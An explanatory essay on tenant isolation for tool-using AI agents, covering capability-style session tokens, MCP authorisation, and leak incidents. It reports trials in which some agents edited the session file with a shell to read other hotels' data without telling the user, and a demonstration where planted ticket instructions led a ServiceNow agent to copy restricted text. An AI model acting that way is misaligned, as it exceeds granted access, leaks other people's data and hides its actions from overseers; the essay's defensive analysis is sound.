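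1. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. The operating system therefore let it write to any file there.
2. Users could name a file in which the compiler should put debugging output.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and a user gave the name of that file.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

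The user did not have permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler was acting on both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

Hardy considered making the compiler check the names that users supplied. But a user might have a good reason to name a file in that directory, and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. He concluded that the system should instead use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give the right to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and nobody without a capability for the billing records could direct output there.

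The support assistant is in the same position as the compiler if it reads invoices through a database login that covers every company. The customer supplies a company number, and the assistant looks up the invoices using its own permission rather than the customer's.

### The stochastic deputy

A programmer can at least correct a compiler's code. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, argue that this remedy isn't available for a language model. They call a program a stochastic deputy if it meets three conditions:

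- **Delegated authority:** it has access to more than the current request requires, and it chooses what to use.
- **Non-deterministic selection:** nothing guarantees that it chooses correctly, and the same input can lead to different choices.
- **Channel confusion:** instructions and data reach it through the same channel, which is what makes prompt injection possible.

The third condition means that a developer can't rely on the model to work out whose authority it is using, since a prompt injection can mislead it about that. The second means that a developer can't rely on testing either, because a thousand successful tests suggest that failures are rare but don't rule them out.

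Developers often let the model supply a tenant identifier and have the server check it. Write *E*(*p*) for the set of tenants that person *p* may access. When the model asks for tenant *t*, the server returns the data if *t* is in *E*(*p*) and refuses otherwise. If an attacker controls what the model asks for, the data within reach is

Reachable(*p*) = the union of Rows(*t*) over all *t* in *E*(*p*),

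which means everything that the person may access, whatever they are working on at the time.

The check works well for an employee of company 2207, because *E*(*p*) contains only 2207 and the server refuses a request for 4182. It is weaker for an outside accountant who handles the invoices of companies 1041, 2207 and 4182. While she works on a ticket from 2207, text planted in the ticket could make the assistant request 4182's invoices. The check passes because she is allowed to see them, and the assistant could then include them in its reply to 2207. The check is weakest if the server applies it to the assistant's own login, because *E*(*p*) then contains every company and the server refuses nothing.

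### Taking the tenant from the signed-in session

Baig and colleagues propose removing the tenant from the model's control. At the support firm, this would work as follows:

1. The customer signs in, and the login service issues a signed token that names her company. Here a token is an access credential.
2. The client attaches the token to each tool call. The model doesn't write it.
3. The server verifies the signature and takes the company from the token. It ignores any other statement of identity in the request.
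4. The model calls `get_invoices(status, limit)`, which has no argument for a company.
5. The database adds the condition `company_id = 2207` to the query, so only that company's rows can come back.

If a ticket contains an instruction to fetch company 4182's invoices, the model can't follow it, because the tool has no parameter for a company number. Any call it makes uses the token for company 2207 and returns that company's invoices. The token works much like one of Hardy's capabilities, since it both identifies the company and gives access to it.

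The last step, row-level filtering, protects against programmers' mistakes as well as the model's. If each tool adds its own filter and a programmer forgets one, that tool returns other companies' data without any error.

Queries that combine tables need a filter on each table. Baig and colleagues studied a hotel-management system in which hotels share some guest records. In the worst case they found, 15.72% of the rows in one table referred to a record belonging to a different hotel. A query that filtered only the first table would have returned guests' names and telephone numbers from other hotels.

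The filter can be in the database or in a single part of the application that handles all queries. Code that tries to bypass a database filter gets an error, while code that bypasses an application filter can read every tenant's data. The hotel system uses an application filter in production because a database filter requires changes to the live database. Baig and colleagues tested the stronger database filter on a local copy.

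The table compares a check of the model's argument with a tenant taken from the session.

| Situation | Server checks the model's company number | Server takes the company from the session |
|---|---|---|
| A customer belongs to one company and the agent asks for another's invoices | The server refuses, if it checks the customer's own rights | The agent can't name the other company |
| An accountant handles three companies and is working on one | The agent can read all three companies' invoices | The agent can read one company's invoices, if the session covers only that company |
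| A programmer forgets the check in a new tool | The tool can return any company's invoices | The database still filters the rows |
| The agent can forge the session's credential | The protection fails | The protection fails |

The design in *The Stochastic Deputy* guarantees only that an agent can't access anything its user may not. A user with several tenants can have a token that lists them all, and the agent can then choose among them. To limit the accountant's assistant to one company, the support firm would have to ask her which company she is working on and issue a token for that company alone.

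### What happened in 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested eight model configurations on hotel tasks. The test account could access three hotels but was working on one. In some trials, the user asked for another hotel's figures to prepare a comparison. The researchers counted a leak whenever the agent obtained data from a hotel other than the one the account was working on.

| Version of the tool | Trials with the comparison request | Leaks |
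|---|---|---|
| The model supplies a hotel number and the server checks it | 41 | 26 |
| The tool has no hotel argument | 56 | 12, none through the tool |
| The model supplies a hotel number, under instructions not to read other hotels' data | 33 | 0 |

In the first version, the agent asked for the other hotel's data in 26 trials, and the server supplied it every time. The researchers had built the server to do this because the account had access to all three hotels. It is debatable whether these were leaks, since someone who manages several hotels would ordinarily ask to compare them. Still, the result shows that checking the argument can't keep an agent to one hotel. Some agents raised concerns about authorisation but still supplied the figures.

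With the instruction in the third version, Claude Opus 5's leaks fell from 18 in 18 trials to none in 18, a better result than the argument against relying on models might suggest. The only other models in those trials were three GPT-5.6 models, which had already declined without the instruction. But even with no leaks in 33 trials, the 95% interval for the true leak rate extends to 10%, and the protection disappears if someone removes the instruction.

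Other trials used openly malicious instructions, placed in the user's message or in a guest's note. With the first version of the tool, Claude Opus 5 leaked nothing in 26 trials and the GPT-5.6 models leaked nothing in 30. GPT-5.4 mini leaked data in 18 of 36 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27 of 36. A firm that relied on the model's judgement could therefore change its risk greatly just by switching models.

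The 12 leaks in the second version are the most useful result. The server read which hotel the session covered from a file that the agents could edit. Eleven Gemini agents and one GPT-5.4 mini agent used a shell to change the file or substitute another, then called the tool again. None told the user. The researchers' first detector looked for a different file, so it found only five of the leaks and missed the seven in which the agent edited the original.

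Removing the tenant argument thus helps only if the agent can't rewrite the session. PocketOS's agent got around its limits by using a more powerful token it found on the disk. In the live hotel system, the session is a signed token, and an agent would need the login service's private key to forge one. The hotel system's server rejected all seven kinds of missing or altered credential in the test, but the researchers didn't test whether it accepted a valid one.

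The design also slowed the live system. A query covering three hotels took 452 milliseconds, compared with 65 for one that only filtered by hotel. For accounts with 15 or more hotels, queries took about ten seconds. Baig and colleagues blame a missing database index for most of this, but they couldn't add one to check. Their evidence comes from a single system, and three of the four researchers work for the company that operates it.

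A second experiment, in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), replayed the same requests under different credentials after agents had encountered an attack. The system carried out 1,649 sampled requests that went beyond the task when it had broad credentials, and none with any of three narrower kinds. Utility was low in a further test on a standard benchmark, so the experiment doesn't establish that agents remain useful under such limits.

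### Users, service accounts and delegated credentials

Filtering by company isn't always enough. A warehouse worker at company 1041 may have no right to see the company's invoices, so the token has to identify the user and their role as well as the company. In the hotel system, the server checks the role before it runs a query, but the role only determines which tools a person can use, so a rule such as "sales staff may see only their own customers' invoices" also needs a filter on individual rows.

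*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) distinguishes calls that run as the user from calls that run as a service account, a login that belongs to a program. If the support assistant uses one service account for everybody, every call reaches the database under the same login, so the database can't apply different rules to different customers. With a delegated credential, the customer's login gives the assistant permission to act for her, and the systems behind the tools can apply her rights to each call.

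A delegated credential can still be too broad. An AI assistant that inherits all of an administrator's rights can do far more damage than one that can only read a single ticket. The firm could let the assistant inherit only the rights that its task requires.

Some jobs run when no user is signed in to delegate access, such as when the firm's agent sends payment reminders overnight. The firm could run the job separately for each company, with a credential that covers only that company, instead of giving one agent access to all of them.

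### What MCP's authorisation rules cover

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional. For servers that support it over the web, MCP's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send a token with every request and the server to confirm that the token was meant for it. This stops someone from using a calendar server's token to read invoices on another server.

A token can also have scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. If a token lacks the scope a call requires, the server can refuse the call and specify what is missing, and the client can then ask for a token with more permissions. Servers can therefore set different requirements for different tools. Soormally writes in *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema* that without per-tool scopes at the software company WunderGraph, every agent that connected could use every tool, so a read-only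 analytics assistant had the same access as an administrator's agent.

Adding scopes for each tool caused problems at first. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test with MCP's official TypeScript kit in which the client lost read permission when it requested write permission, then lost write permission when it requested read permission again. The browser kept opening for a new login. Under the July 2026 revision, clients should request the old and new scopes together.

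A scope such as `invoices:read` doesn't specify whose invoices. MCP allows a server to base the required scopes on a call's arguments, so the support firm could require a separate scope for company 4182. But MCP has no rule about tenants or database rows, so a server can follow the specification and still return the wrong company's data. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) reports that the July revision clarifies how established login standards apply to MCP and adds no fundamentally new concepts.

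The revision also removed sessions from the protocol. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* concludes that a server can no longer trust a call just because it trusted the connection, and must decide on each call separately. The support firm therefore has to read the customer's company from the token on every call.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined servers that anyone can reach over the internet. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports their finding that 40.55% of 7,973 live servers offered tools without authentication. Some of these may provide only public information, which needs no login. But if a server holds private data and doesn't identify its callers, it can't filter that data by tenant.

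### An agent that followed a planted instruction

AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated a leak between users in Now Assist, a set of AI agents from the business software company ServiceNow. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. A user with few privileges created a ticket containing hidden instructions for any agent that read it to copy the description of a restricted ticket into this one. When an administrator's agent processed the ticket, it had a second agent do the copying, and the first user could then read the restricted text.

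According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni's Aaron Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the cause was the default configuration, not a bug in the AI. AppOmni reported a demonstration, not an attack on a customer, and it benefits from publicising the risk because it sells a product that monitors such agents.

Taking the user's identity from the session wouldn't have prevented this leak. The agents ran with the administrator's rights, which permitted them to read the restricted ticket and edit the other one. The harm came from moving text to a place where someone with fewer rights could read it.

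A narrower credential would have helped, such as one that let the agent read a single ticket and change only its category. AppOmni recommends separating agents with different duties and requiring a person to approve changes to records. A reviewer would have a good chance of catching the problem here, because an administrator who asked only for a ticket's category would have a reason to question a change to its description. The approval prompt would need to show where the new text came from.

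### Leaks caused by software faults

On 4 June 2025, the project-management company Asana found that its MCP server, released on 1 May, could show users data from other organisations. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers, which said the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of the server. Asana took the server offline, corrected the code and restored the service on 17 June. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports the company's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. Asana said that no attack had caused the problem, and there was no indication that anyone had viewed the exposed data.

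Lyons notes that Asana's incident report doesn't explain the coding error, so it is unclear whether filtering in the database would have prevented the incident. Nothing in the report suggests that a model requested the wrong data.

A fault in MCP's official TypeScript SDK shows why this distinction matters. According to PolicyLayer's *MCP TypeScript SDK*, a server that reused one connection object for several clients could send one client's results to another. The fault affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3, and version 1.26.0 raises an error instead of silently mixing up the results. Suppose an employee of tenant 4182 asks for her own company's invoices. The model makes the right call, a reviewer correctly approves it, and the database returns the right rows, but the server sends them to somebody at tenant 2207.

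Developers can prevent this only by keeping each client's connection separate and testing with several users at once. Baig and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with database connections. If the application reuses a connection without resetting it, the next user can inherit the previous user's tenant.

Version 1.27.2 of the Python kit fixes a flaw in its checks on who could use a session. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52869* adds that if several users share one registered client, the server's operator must also make sure the software records each user's identity. Otherwise the check does not separate users of the same client.

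| Case | Did a model ask for the wrong thing? | What could have prevented the leak | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow demonstration | Yes, after reading planted instructions | Narrower rights for the agent, or approval of the change | The vendor called the behaviour intended and updated its documentation |
| Asana's MCP server | No sign of it | Correct server code | Asana fixed the code in June 2025 |
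| MCP's TypeScript kit | No | A separate connection object for each client | Version 1.26.0 fixes it |
| MCP's Python kit | No | A session check for each user | Version 1.27.2 fixes it |

### Where review still helps

Some people may lawfully see many tenants' data. The support firm's staff, for example, might have permission to open any customer's invoices, but only to help that customer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a valid token proves only that a known program is calling, not that the call fits the current task or that the result will go to the right recipient.

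The firm can have the system enforce part of this. For example, it could let an employee's assistant open company 4182's invoices only while that employee has an open ticket from 4182. This rule would cover most of the work without any approval prompts. It wouldn't cover an employee who needs both companies' records to investigate a payment that company 2207 made to 4182 by mistake.

A prompt is useful in that case. It could show the employee that the ticket comes from 2207 but the assistant is trying to open 4182's invoices, and require a reason. An employee who hadn't asked for those invoices would probably notice. For especially sensitive records, the firm could send the request to a supervisor, since an employee who is misusing the system will approve their own request.

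The recorded reason would also help if someone later questioned the access. The hotel system's log shows which tables a query used but not which filter it applied. If a user has access to two hotels' data and an agent reads the wrong hotel's data for them, the log entry looks the same as a correct one.

Bulk reads may need a reviewer's approval even within one company. An assistant answering a question about one invoice doesn't need to export 50,000 of them, and a reviewer can easily tell the difference if the approval prompt gives the number of records. Exports that large should be rare enough for reviewers to read each prompt properly.

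The limit has to apply to a running total, as with the forty-cent searches, because an agent could otherwise read the 50,000 invoices in 50 smaller calls.
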